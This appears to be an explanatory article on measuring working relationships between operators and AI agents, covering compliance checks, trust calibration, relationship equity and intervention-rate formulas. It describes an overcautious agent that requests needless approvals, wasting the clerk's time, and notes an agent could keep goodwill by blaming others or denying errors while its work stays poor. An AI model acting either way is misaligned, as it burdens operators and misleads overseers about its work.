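# Measuring the Quality of Working Relationships Between Operators and AI Agents

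## Operators, agents and why rule-following is not enough

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's customer database, to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it, sets its task and limits, and is responsible for supervising it. Operators commonly check whether an agent has followed its rules, but an agent can follow every rule and still waste its operator's time or win more trust than its work deserves. Another approach is to count how often people stop the agent, correct it, overrule it, redo its work or complain about it. Such counts may or may not track the quality of the working relationship. Researchers faced this measurement problem in aviation, medicine and customer service well before AI agents existed.

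### The terms

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, acknowledges this and provisionally defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) draws four properties of agents from earlier research: the person and the system share the initiative; the system acts in an environment rather than only producing text; it works through several steps; and people can oversee it, intervene and recover from its mistakes. The paper adds that some products sold as "AI agents" may not fully have any of these properties.

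"Operator" has two established uses. In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, the operator is the person at the controls, such as a pilot or a technician in a power station. AI companies use the word for the business that deploys a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals that reach the model through its programming interface, typically to build a product. Users are the people who then talk to it. An operator in this sense writes instructions in advance and often does not watch the conversation, which is almost the opposite of a pilot's position. Both kinds of operator, however, are responsible for supervision.

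In coding, the operator and the user are often one person. A developer starts the agent, tells it what to build, reads the result and stops it when it goes wrong. In customer service, a bank deploys the agent and a customer talks to it. The two may want different things, and a customer who asks for a refund outside the bank's policy may be annoyed when the agent does what the bank asked. Any measure of the relationship therefore has to specify whether it covers the operator's relationship with the agent or the user's.

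Four kinds of event recur in the research. An *intervention* is any human act that stops, redirects, corrects or takes over an agent's work while it is under way. An *override* is a human decision that replaces a specific recommendation or action of an automated system, as when a doctor prescribes a drug despite a software warning. *Pushback* is a message from a user that corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports that it failed. *Rework* is the effort people spend redoing, repairing or discarding work the agent has delivered.

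The boundaries are less firm than these definitions suggest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions, sorts pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports, and labels interruptions separately. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, counts interruptions as pushback, along with any change of direction that the agent's conduct provoked. It also counts questions that cast doubt on one of the agent's choices, but excludes messages that answer the agent's question or add information the agent could not have had. An irritated tone is not enough by itself, so the labeller has to judge the message in light of the agent's latest work. Two teams could apply these schemes to the same session and report different rates of pushback.

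Measures of rework have a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines of code, replaces 20 of them itself, and the developer keeps 60. Baumann and colleagues would put its "coding efficiency" at 60%, the share of everything it wrote that the developer kept, and its "code survival rate" at 75%, the share of its net output of 80 lines. Agents typically rewrite their own code because a user has objected, so the efficiency figure reflects some user dissatisfaction that the survival rate leaves out, even though the survival rate seems the purer measure of what the developer threw away.

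### What a compliance check records

A compliance check compares a record of the agent's actions with a written list of requirements. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, counts a violation if the agent skips a required verification step, misstates a policy, or makes an irreversible change such as a cancellation without a clear signal that the customer wants it. *Beyond IVR* (2026) scores customer-support agents on how closely they follow a prescribed sequence of actions.

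Operators have good reason to run such checks, because an agent can break a rule and still reach the correct final state. For example, it might process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Tests that measure only outcomes can miss these breaches. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, addresses this weakness.

The gap in the other direction, where agents obey the prohibitions but fail the task, is at least as wide. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and includes 2,640 trials with at least one prohibition, such as a forbidden action or a record the agent must not change. Agents respected every prohibition in 2,408 trials (91.2%) but met all the task's requirements in only 1,764 (66.8%). Of the 876 failures, 644 broke no prohibition. An operator who checked only the prohibitions would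 estimate a failure rate of about 9%, but the actual rate was 33%.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separated the two scores by experiment. They took 48 computer tasks with full instructions and wrote variants of each in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Across 20,160 runs, unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, while most runs stayed compliant. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. Part of the fall in completion came from agents that sensibly stopped to ask a question and could not continue because the experiment supplied no answers.

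Field records also show that rule-breaking is only part of the trouble. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a violated constraint in 38.33% of the breakdowns that drew a developer's objection. Adding a completion score would not capture everything that a compliance score misses. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial products on deliberately simple tasks. Participants generally completed the tasks, but they struggled with agents that presumed their trust without earning it and overwhelmed them with communication. Neither problem would count as a broken rule or an unfinished task.

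### Two agents with perfect scores

An invented case shows how much two compliant agents can differ. A small firm has 40 supplier invoices to match against orders. Matching them by hand takes its clerk ten minutes each, or 400 minutes in total. The rules are to pay nothing, delete nothing, and ask before changing a supplier's bank details.

Agent A asks permission 60 times, mostly for steps that no rule covers, such as opening a file. Each request takes the clerk a minute. Agent A also leaves 18 of the 40 invoices so muddled that the clerk has to redo them from scratch, which takes ten minutes each. Agent B asks three times, each time because a supplier's bank details have changed, and leaves two invoices to redo. Neither agent breaks a rule, so both score 100%. Excluding checking, which both agents' work needs, agent A uses 240 minutes of the clerk's time and agent B uses 23.

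Agent A is plausible. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, reports that unnecessary questions can waste a user's effort without improving the result, partly because they add irrelevant material to the model's context.

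Agent A's constant requests may also make the clerk a worse supervisor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve every command stop paying close attention to what they approve. The one request that deserves thought, about a change of bank details, may arrive after dozens of routine ones.

An agent can also ask too few questions. Li and colleagues started from the problem of models that settle on one reading of an unclear request and give a confidently wrong answer. Agent B does well because it asks its three questions where the answers matter. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, provides the standard that an agent should ask only when the value of the information outweighs the disruption of asking. A compliance check measures neither the value nor the disruption.

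### Work-to-rule

Trade unions have long exploited the difference between obeying rules and getting work done. In a work-to-rule, staff follow the rules exactly and do nothing more. In *Two Cheers for Anarchism* (2012), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers in dispute with the city would all start following every traffic regulation at once, which brought traffic to a halt. Workers in a dispute at Caterpillar, the American machinery maker, gave up the quicker methods they had devised on the job and went back to the procedures its engineers had specified. Scott argues that these tactics work because no office or factory can get its work done without informal understandings and improvisation outside the rules.

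The English courts considered working to rule in 1972, after railway unions told their members to do it. Drivers spent unreasonably long checking their engines and ignored another rule in the same book, which required them to make every effort to keep the trains running. In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the Court of Appeal held that the instruction involved breaches of contract. Lord Denning rejected the defence "I am only obeying the rule book", partly because the drivers meant to cause disruption and partly because people must read rules reasonably and in line with how they have applied them in practice. Lord Justice Buckley relied on an implied duty to serve the employer faithfully. This may no longer be the law, since the trade-union law firm Thompsons, in a note on *Burgess v Stevedoring Services* (2002), described the ASLEF position as one that had held "up until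 now".

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because the drivers had a grievance and meant to cause chaos, whereas an agent that asks permission to open each file may simply have poor judgment or badly drafted instructions. Denning's point about motive therefore does not carry over, but his point about reasonable reading still applies, since the operator loses the same hours whatever the cause. The drivers ignored the rule that kept the trains on time, "make every effort", which is much harder to turn into a checklist item than an engine check.

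### Why instructions are always incomplete

Writing better rules has limits, which economists and legal scholars have studied in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their reasoning to AI. A complete contract would specify what follows from every possible action in every possible state of the world, and almost no contract does. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties surely did not intend to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

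They list several reasons for the gaps. People cannot foresee every circumstance. Thinking through and drafting terms for remote cases takes more effort than it is worth. Some conditions cannot be verified by a court or described without ambiguity. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to reward functions, the numerical goals that developers use to train AI systems, and conclude that errors in them are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right response to each. An operator's written instructions resemble a contract more closely than a reward function does, so the argument should apply to them at least as strongly.

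Between people, custom and law fill many of the gaps in instructions, but an agent has to infer what a sensible employee would know. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its customer-service agent not to discuss the weather. The instruction looks odd, but a new employee would probably guess that the airline wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays. They grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but they generally prefer to train for judgment because rules often don't cover the situations that arise. They also admit that relying on judgment sacrifices some "evaluability". The more an operator leaves to an agent's judgment, the less of the agent's conduct a compliance check can cover.

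### Four signals and the test of a proxy

Interactions between the operator and the agent are another source of evidence, with four candidate signals. One is stakeholder sentiment, which covers what operators, users and customers express about the agent.

| Signal | What counts | Possible denominators |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Stopping, redirecting, correcting or taking over work under way | Actions, turns, sessions, tasks |
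| Overrides | Human decisions that replace a specific recommendation or action | Recommendations shown, actions proposed |
| Stakeholder sentiment | Ratings, survey answers, expressed frustration | People surveyed, conversations, messages |
| Rework | Redoing, repairing or discarding delivered work | Items delivered, lines of code, hours of work |

Each is a proxy, a countable substitute for a quality that nobody can observe directly. A valid proxy should change in a known direction when the working relationship improves, and should not change much for unrelated reasons. In its own data, Anthropic uses the length of an agent's turn, the stretch of work between starting and stopping, as a sign of how much autonomy people grant, but calls this measure "an imperfect proxy". Turns get shorter when a more capable model finishes the same job sooner, and longer when users attempt harder jobs, so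 the average can stay the same when both happen.

Counting interventions has the same problem. A clerk who approves everything unread will never intervene, whichever agent processes the invoices. The firm needs its clerk to have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand, but a clerk who trusts the agent far too much may also record no interventions. Rework is also an unreliable measure on its own, because a clerk who doesn't check the work finds nothing to redo.

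A valid proxy also needs a clear denominator, because the choice of denominator can reverse which agent looks better. Suppose agent A, which works in tiny steps, takes 600 actions to process the 40 invoices and the clerk intervenes six times. Agent B takes 200 actions to process the same invoices and the clerk intervenes four times. Agent A's intervention rate is lower per action (1% against 2%) but higher per invoice (15% against 10%).

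The available records often determine the choice of unit. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, so it reports interruptions per turn and interventions per session. It cannot reliably group the requests that other companies' software sends to its models into sessions, so for those it counts individual tool calls, each a single use of a tool. For the firm with the invoices, the natural unit is the invoice, because the clerk would otherwise have to process each one by hand.

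## Theories of trust and working relationships with machines

An operator needs some idea of the quality an intervention rate stands for to judge whether the rate is a good proxy. Automation researchers have proposed several such qualities. Older theories concern whether people rely on a machine when they should. Newer ones concern the history that builds up between person and machine, and how well the machine adapts to the person.

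### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), named the main ways reliance goes wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation or using it too little. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers forget how rarely the event they want to detect occurs. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 invoices for fraud, and ten are fraudulent. It flags all ten, but also 2% of the honest ones, which is about 200. Fewer than one flag in twenty is genuine, so a clerk who starts to ignore the flags is reacting sensibly to experience.

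Parasuraman and Riley also describe *automation abuse*, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the people involved, who are left to do whatever the machine doesn't. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. If a firm makes one clerk approve the output of thirty agents, the firm has arguably caused the clerk's inattention, and judging the clerk by the errors they miss puts the blame on the wrong party.

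Misuse and disuse may not show up in a count of interventions. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused an automated navigation system by failing to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The example of disuse is a group of paper-mill workers who rejected automated controllers, and people who have stopped using a system do not interrupt it. A low intervention rate can therefore occur with a good relationship, misuse or disuse. To tell them apart, an operator also needs to know how much people use the agent and how often it is wrong.

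### Calibrated trust

Lee and See explain misuse and disuse largely through trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust may lead to reliance, which is a behaviour, but workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation also affect whether people rely on it. A clerk who trusts an agent may still match an invoice by hand because explaining the job would take longer, and one who distrusts it may approve everything it produces because the payments are due that night. Interventions, overrides and rework are behaviours, so they are direct evidence of reliance but only indirect evidence of trust.

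Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits the system. A hypothetical agent might match invoices to orders correctly 98% of the time but pick the right tax code only 60% of the time.

*Calibration* is how closely an operator's trust in an agent matches the agent's capability. A clerk who expects the agent to get 98% of tax codes right when its actual accuracy is lower overtrusts it and is likely to let errors through. A clerk who expects it to get only 60% of matches right when its actual accuracy is higher distrusts it and will probably redo work that was fine.

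*Resolution* is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an agent scores 38 points lower on tax codes than on matching, and a clerk expects 82% on matching and 78% on tax codes. The clerk has noticed which task the agent does worse, but expects a gap of only four points, so the clerk's trust has low resolution.

*Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A clerk whose trust has low functional specificity has a single opinion of the whole agent. If the agent does equal amounts of both tasks, its overall accuracy is 79%, and a clerk who expects 79% on each task checks the matches too much and the tax codes too little. An operator who compares one overall intervention rate with one overall error rate makes the same mistake. A clerk whose trust has high temporal specificity responds to changes in the agent's accuracy over time.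 If a supplier adopts a new invoice format and matching accuracy drops to 70% for a week, this clerk checks more that week and then eases off.

Specificity is difficult in practice. De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, describe an experiment in which people supervised four drones and could check each drone's automated reading of an image. For some participants, one drone was right only 70% of the time while the other three were always right. Participants who received information about the drones' performance appropriately checked the faulty one most. But they also checked the three perfect drones more often, and trusted them less, than informed participants whose four drones were all perfect. The researchers call this the "system-wide trust effect". It suggests that one bad agent could lead an operator with several agents to check,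 and perhaps override, the good ones more often.

The amount of trust is a poor guide to how well a team is doing. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) found that the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust score (73.2) and the lowest rate of task success (33.4%), while the most productive scenario had the lowest trust. The study had no human participants, though. In experiments with people, a failure lowers trust about one and a half times as much as a success raises it, but in the simulation a failure lowered trust far less than a success raised it. This may partly explain the high trust in the unreliable robot.

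Trust calibration is still the dominant framework. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) finds that research on trust in human-AI teams focuses mainly on avoiding too much or too little trust and on repairing trust. But the framework is not fully settled. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) describes trust calibration as "heterogeneously defined and measured". *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) found that questionnaire answers separated into two factors, trust and distrust, whereas Lee and See place them on a single scale.

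### The relational view

A clerk who knows that the agent gets 60% of tax codes right, and therefore checks every one, has perfectly calibrated trust, but the work is tedious. The relational view is an attempt to explain what is still wrong with this working relationship.

The idea of trust calibration developed around supervisory control, in which a capable machine does a well-defined job while a person watches and decides when to rely on it. The usual remedy for misplaced trust is better information at the right time. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the John Lee of *Trust in automation*) argue that this is too narrow for open-ended work. There, one party often knows things the other does not, and some decisions stay hard however well the two communicate. People who receive too much information may tire and hand over both the work and the feeling of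 responsibility for it to the machine.

On this view, the goal is to support a continuing process of trusting in which the person and the machine influence each other, rather than to maximise trust or even calibrate it. The machine contributes *responsivity*, by which Chiou and Lee mean the ability to foresee what is needed and respond helpfully as situations vary, given the goals of the setting. They acknowledge the criticism that the relational view needs a more testable form, and they intend responsivity to supply one, since people can rate it. They propose five criteria, shown here with invented examples from the invoice case.

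| Criterion | What the machine should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have the resources its task needs, and give timely notice when it lacks them | Report that a scanned invoice is illegible |
| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and notice what they miss | Point out a changed bank account that the clerk has passed over |
| Collaboration | Make the division of work clear and show a suitable degree of initiative | Match routine invoices unprompted and leave disputes to the clerk |
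| Contextualisation | Monitor and interpret changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities | Adjust to a supplier's new invoice format |
| Prioritisation | Put shared goals first when they conflict with the person's local goals | Refuse to skip the bank-details check when the clerk is in a hurry |

Prioritisation makes complaint counts harder to interpret. An agent that refuses to skip the bank-details check is serving the firm, but the clerk may well respond with irritation, pushback or an override. The agent would then score well on responsivity but badly on several of the proxies.

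The criteria have had only limited validation. The project team drew up 15 items from its own knowledge of problems in human-machine work, then grouped them into the five criteria. The team searched the literature, found 2,981 titles, and prioritized the 315 it marked as highly relevant for full review. Chiou and Lee report substantial support for every criterion and no gaps, although some items were much easier to support than others. This support shows the criteria are plausible, but not that people can rate them consistently or that the ratings predict anything.

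By September 2025 there were six criteria, with communication now separate, and a rating tool called MATRIX. Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) report in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* that survey respondents gave machines higher scores for tasks the machines suited than for tasks they did not. This is a minimum requirement, since almost any measure of general approval would probably pass the same test. In a more demanding experiment, 110 participants carry out a simulated intelligence task, searching hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat with the help of a language model that is either high or low in responsivity. The team has so far presented only pilot data, which show higher ratings in the high-responsivity condition. These data do not show how responsivity relates to performance, trust and behaviour, which the experiment is also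 meant to examine.

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) offer another alternative, which they call trust satisficing. A team needs enough trust for its current task, and that amount changes with the situation. People might trust a robot enough to let it search a building, but not enough to let it choose between watching a target and helping a civilian to safety. When trust falls short, the team can raise it or reduce the amount it needs, for instance by temporarily giving a person more control. An increase in human takeovers could therefore be a sign that the team is working as planned.

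### Relationship equity

In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) make the past central, whereas the ideas above give it little weight. They do this through *relationship equity*, the goodwill that two parties build up or use up as they work together. They apply the idea to AI agents as well as physical robots, and propose it as a predictor of a relationship's future health.

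The idea comes from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples. Gottman recorded partners' interactions moment by moment and plotted a running total of positive expressions minus negative ones, called a point graph. Couples whose positive expressions consistently outnumbered their negative ones had better outcomes, however intense their exchanges were. De Visser and colleagues cite studies that found a similar pattern in human work teams, where the ratio of positive to negative expressions predicted performance and members' satisfaction.

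One model treats the relationship between two parties as something like a bank account. Each positive act adds to the balance and each negative one reduces it. Both ordinary work and deliberate acts, such as an apology or an explanation, can change the balance, which also affects how people interpret what happens next. A mistake may do little damage when there is plenty of goodwill, but a similar mistake can shake a relationship that is already in deficit.

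The balance should also affect how the parties organise their work. When equity is low, de Visser and colleagues expect more formal agreements, because explicit rules reduce the risk of depending on a partner one doesn't much trust. Such an agreement specifies what each party must do and when. For example, it might require the agent to ask the clerk for approval whenever a supplier's bank details change. When equity is high, people can rely more on informal understandings. If this is right, a growing list of approval rules might be a sign of a deteriorating relationship. But a new auditor might equally have asked for the rules, so an operator would have to know why they were added.

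De Visser and colleagues deliberately left the measurement of trust unspecified because the concept has many facets and disciplines measure it differently. They do suggest measuring equity as the area under the point graph. Suppose two agents each work six sessions with the clerk, and each session ends in thanks (+1) or a complaint (−1). Agent C receives three thanks and then three complaints, so its running balance is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Agent D receives the complaints first, so its balance is −1, −2, −3, −2, −1, 0. Both have the same complaint rate and the same final balance, but adding up the balances to approximate the area gives 9 for agent C and −9 for agent D. Agent C scores much higher even though it is getting worse and agent D is improving. Early goodwill may in fact cushion later failures, but an operator deciding which agent to keep would probably prefer agent D.

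An agent may also gain goodwill it has not earned. De Visser and colleagues' list of trust repair methods includes apology and explanation, but also blaming someone else and denying that any error occurred. An agent could presumably use good manners to keep its relationship equity positive while its work stayed poor. The model guards against this in theory by predicting that miscalibrated trust will reduce equity and by assuming that both parties are sincere and benevolent. De Visser and colleagues present these claims as propositions for researchers to test.

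### Where calibration is hard to apply

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to using calibration as a general-purpose standard. They use "bidirectional alignment" to mean people and AI tools adjusting to each other. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog, with a storm approaching, and asks an AI tool which path to take. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. The recommendation was trustworthy and the hiker relied on it, so by the calibration standard nothing went wrong. But perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back or called someone with more experience.

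Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, people know the options and possible outcomes, and know or could in principle learn the probabilities. In a *large-world* problem, some of the goals, options or outcomes are unknown. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits small worlds because it requires a fixed benchmark, fixed goals and options, and someone who can tell whether the AI was right. In a large world, the AI may change what its user wants, and with it the standard for judging its advice. The harder questions there are how to decide and what the decision is about, and a person who can only accept or reject a recommendation has no chance to raise them.

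Benk and Sokol's argument is about scope and is not based on an experiment. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they admit that judging a decision by its process is difficult, because few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success. The distinction is still useful to an operator. Matching an invoice to an order has a right answer, so the firm can check whether an override was correct. It has no such check for a decision about whether to drop a supplier, where an override may reflect a reasonable disagreement about what the firm wants.

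Calibration is hard to measure even where right answers exist. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tried to measure it during use. The chatbot computed a score between 0 and 1 for the user's trust, mainly from whether the user accepted each response, and another for the system's trustworthiness. It recorded over-trust when the trust score was higher by more than a small threshold, and under-trust when it was lower by more than the same threshold. Fifteen people used the chatbot for legal, financial or hiring tasks, with 144 steps in total, while a hidden researcher planted flaws and corrections.

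In Ding and colleagues' study, all 15 sessions began in under-trust, before participants had seen a response, even though they rated their intention to trust the chatbot at 5 out of 7 on average. The measuring method produced this under-trust. The researchers set the system's starting trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. Users' starting scores came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. With the thresholds used, a participant would have needed an average answer above 6 out of 7 to start as well calibrated. A general test score is also weak evidence of how a model will handle a particular legal task.

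The later readings had problems too. The system's score changed when the researcher logged a flaw, before the participant had seen the response, so a planted flaw could register as over-trust for one step whatever the participant thought of it. Ding and colleagues had set the strictest threshold for legal work, where they judged the risks highest, but legal sessions triggered the fewest warnings because the gaps there were smaller. In 16 of 25 cases, the users' score did not change after a planted flaw. Users may have missed the flaws, or they may have noticed them and accepted the response anyway, which would have barely affected a score that gave acceptance about 85% of the weight.

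Ding and colleagues present these results as a finding about their software rather than its users, which is right given that they had only 15 participants. They recommend starting from evidence about the task at hand, or reporting no calibration state until there is enough evidence. They also conclude that a single difference between two scores leaves out too much, because it does not show whether the user or the estimate of the system is wrong. An operator risks the same error if it compares an agent's published benchmark score with its own staff's acceptance rate.

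### The dispute over the word "relationship"

Some of this theory draws on marriages and friendships, and one fair objection is that the comparison misleads. Webb and Hunt give the example of a rescue worker who imagines a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when it is running simple loops of observing and acting. The worker may then expect loyalty in a situation the designers never considered. Lee and See adapted the vocabulary of trust for a similar reason. Trust between people depends partly on benevolence. For automation, they replace benevolence with *purpose*, meaning whether people are using the system as its designers intended, so any good intentions belong to the designers. De Visser and colleagues acknowledge that relationships with robots are currently asymmetrical, with the human making up for the robot's lack of social ability.

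AI agents add a further difficulty because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep its name. The goodwill that a clerk has built up over six months is then directed at a system that no longer exists. Designers can also pursue safe and effective use without asking anyone to regard the software as a partner. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Shneiderman (2020) argues for combining high levels of automation with high levels of human control.

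CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, holds that human-machine teaming "is, most basically, a relationship", shaped by the person, the machine and their interactions. Chiou and Lee make this point more useful by treating the pair as the smallest unit of analysis, because adding up separate assessments of the person and the machine leaves out how each depends on the other. An intervention rate, for example, describes a pair, since the same agent may need constant correction from a clerk who writes vague instructions and almost none from a colleague who writes clear ones. It can be measured without assuming that the person or the agent has feelings about the other.

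The reply justifies measuring the pair, but not everything the metaphor implies. Relationship equity in particular depends on an emotional resource, and with present agents it is safest to assume that only the human side matters, though that side could still be important. Suppose two clerks have seen the same agent make the same errors this month, but one had an excellent year with it beforehand and the other a miserable one. De Visser and colleagues' model predicts that the next mistake will damage the second clerk's trust more. If it does not, an operator could drop the idea of equity and track only recent errors.

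## What an intervention rate measures, and tests with planted errors

An operator that tracks only recent errors still has to find them, and its records mostly contain errors that somebody noticed. An intervention rate is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it depends on how accurate the agent is, how well the supervisor spots errors, and how often the supervisor steps in when nothing is wrong. Separating these influences requires information from outside the ordinary records. One way to get it is to plant errors and see whether the supervisor catches them.

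### The formula

Suppose a clerk watches an agent's actions and can intervene in any of them. Let e be the agent's error rate, the share of its actions that are wrong. Let d be the clerk's catch rate, the share of wrong actions in which the clerk intervenes. Let f be the rate of needless interventions, the share of correct actions in which the clerk intervenes anyway. Caught errors then make up e·d of all actions. Correct actions make up 1 − e of the total, so needless interventions make up (1 − e)·f. The intervention rate, I, is the sum:

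I = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The share of actions that are errors nobody catches is e·(1 − d).

Two invented firms, a builder and a dentist, each have a clerk who supervises an agent. The builder's agent gets 10% of its actions wrong. The builder's clerk catches 30% of those errors and needlessly interrupts 2% of the correct actions. The dentist's agent gets 4% of its actions wrong. The dentist's clerk catches 90% of those errors and needlessly interrupts 1.25% of the correct actions.

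| Per 1,000 actions | Builder | Dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 36 |
| Errors missed | 70 | 4 |
| Correct actions interrupted | 18 | 12 |
| All interventions | 48 | 48 |

Both firms have an intervention rate of 4.8%, but missed errors make up 7% of actions at the builder's and 0.4% at the dentist's.

The rate can also rise when supervision improves. If the builder trains its clerk to catch 60% of errors instead of 30%, the intervention rate rises from 4.8% to 7.8% while missed errors fall from 7% to 4%. A manager could mistake the higher rate for a sign of trouble. Better supervision may also explain the finding that experienced users of coding agents interrupt them more often than beginners do. The rate can also fall when supervision gets worse, which becomes a problem if a manager rewards low rates.

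Needless interventions strongly affect the intervention rate. Because 90% of the builder's actions are correct, raising f by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the intervention rate, while raising the catch rate by one point adds only 0.1. A change in the intervention rate from one month to the next may therefore reflect how fussy the clerk has become more than anything the agent has done.

A clerk who reviews an agent's actions has the same four possible outcomes as the airport screener in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, who can stop or pass a bag that does or does not contain a threat. Signal detection theory uses the rates of correct and needless alarms to separate *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from *criterion*, the threshold for deciding that a target is present (definitions from Caruso, Fox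 and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). On the usual scales, the builder's clerk has a sensitivity of about 1.5 and the dentist's about 3.5. The builder's clerk also has a stricter criterion (about 1.3 against 0.5) and so needs more evidence before stepping in. Training might improve the builder's clerk's sensitivity, and saying that false alarms are welcome might be enough to relax the criterion.

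The formula counts a misspelt name and a payment to a fraudster as equal errors. It also counts an intervention as needless when the clerk has changed their mind about what they want, though neither party did anything wrong.

### Working back to the error rate

An operator knows I from its logs but does not know e, d or f. It can find them with an audit and a test. In the audit, someone reviews a sample of the interventions and finds the share that were justified, p. Justified interventions make up I·p of all actions. They are also the errors the clerk caught, which make up e·d. So e·d = I·p, and

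e = I·p/d

At the builder's, 30 of the 48 interventions were justified, so p is 62.5%. If d, measured with planted errors, is 30%, then e is 0.048 × 0.625 / 0.30, or 10%. At the dentist's, 36 of the 48 were justified, so p is 75%, and with d at 90%, e is 0.048 × 0.75 / 0.90, or 4%. Both match the rates given at the start. The rate of needless interventions, f, is I·(1 − p)/(1 − e).

The formula works only if the clerk catches planted errors about as often as real ones. Suppose the clerk catches 30% of real errors, but the planted ones are more obvious and the clerk catches 60% of them. The formula then underestimates both the agent's error rate, at 5% instead of 10%, and the missed errors, at 2% of actions instead of 7%.

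The mix of planted errors matters as much as their difficulty. A clerk might catch 90% of wrong totals but only 20% of wrong tax codes. If the operator plants equal numbers of each, the measured catch rate will be 55%. If nine in ten of the agent's real errors are wrong tax codes and the rest are wrong totals, the true catch rate is 27%. The operator would get a better estimate by planting copies of the agent's real errors, though it can copy only those it has found.

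### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A catch rate measures whether a clerk stops errors, but not whether the clerk would have avoided them without the agent. Experiments on AI advice usually address this by having people decide before and after seeing the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built a measure on this sequence, using only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. When the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

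They score the remaining cases separately:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

A perfect score is 100% on both. Accepting all advice gives 100% on the first and zero on the second, and ignoring all advice gives the reverse.

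Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict scored 29.6% on AI reliance and 71.9% on self-reliance. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict scored 38.9% on AI reliance, a borderline significant rise, and 69.5% on self-reliance, which was not significantly different.

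Participants without highlighting switched to the AI's answer at nearly the same rate when switching was right (29.6% of cases) as when it was wrong (28.1%). The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates could also mean that participants couldn't tell good advice from bad. Their first answers were 55.5% accurate on a task where guessing would give 50%, so they probably had little basis for judging the advice. With highlighting, the two rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which suggests some ability to tell the difference.

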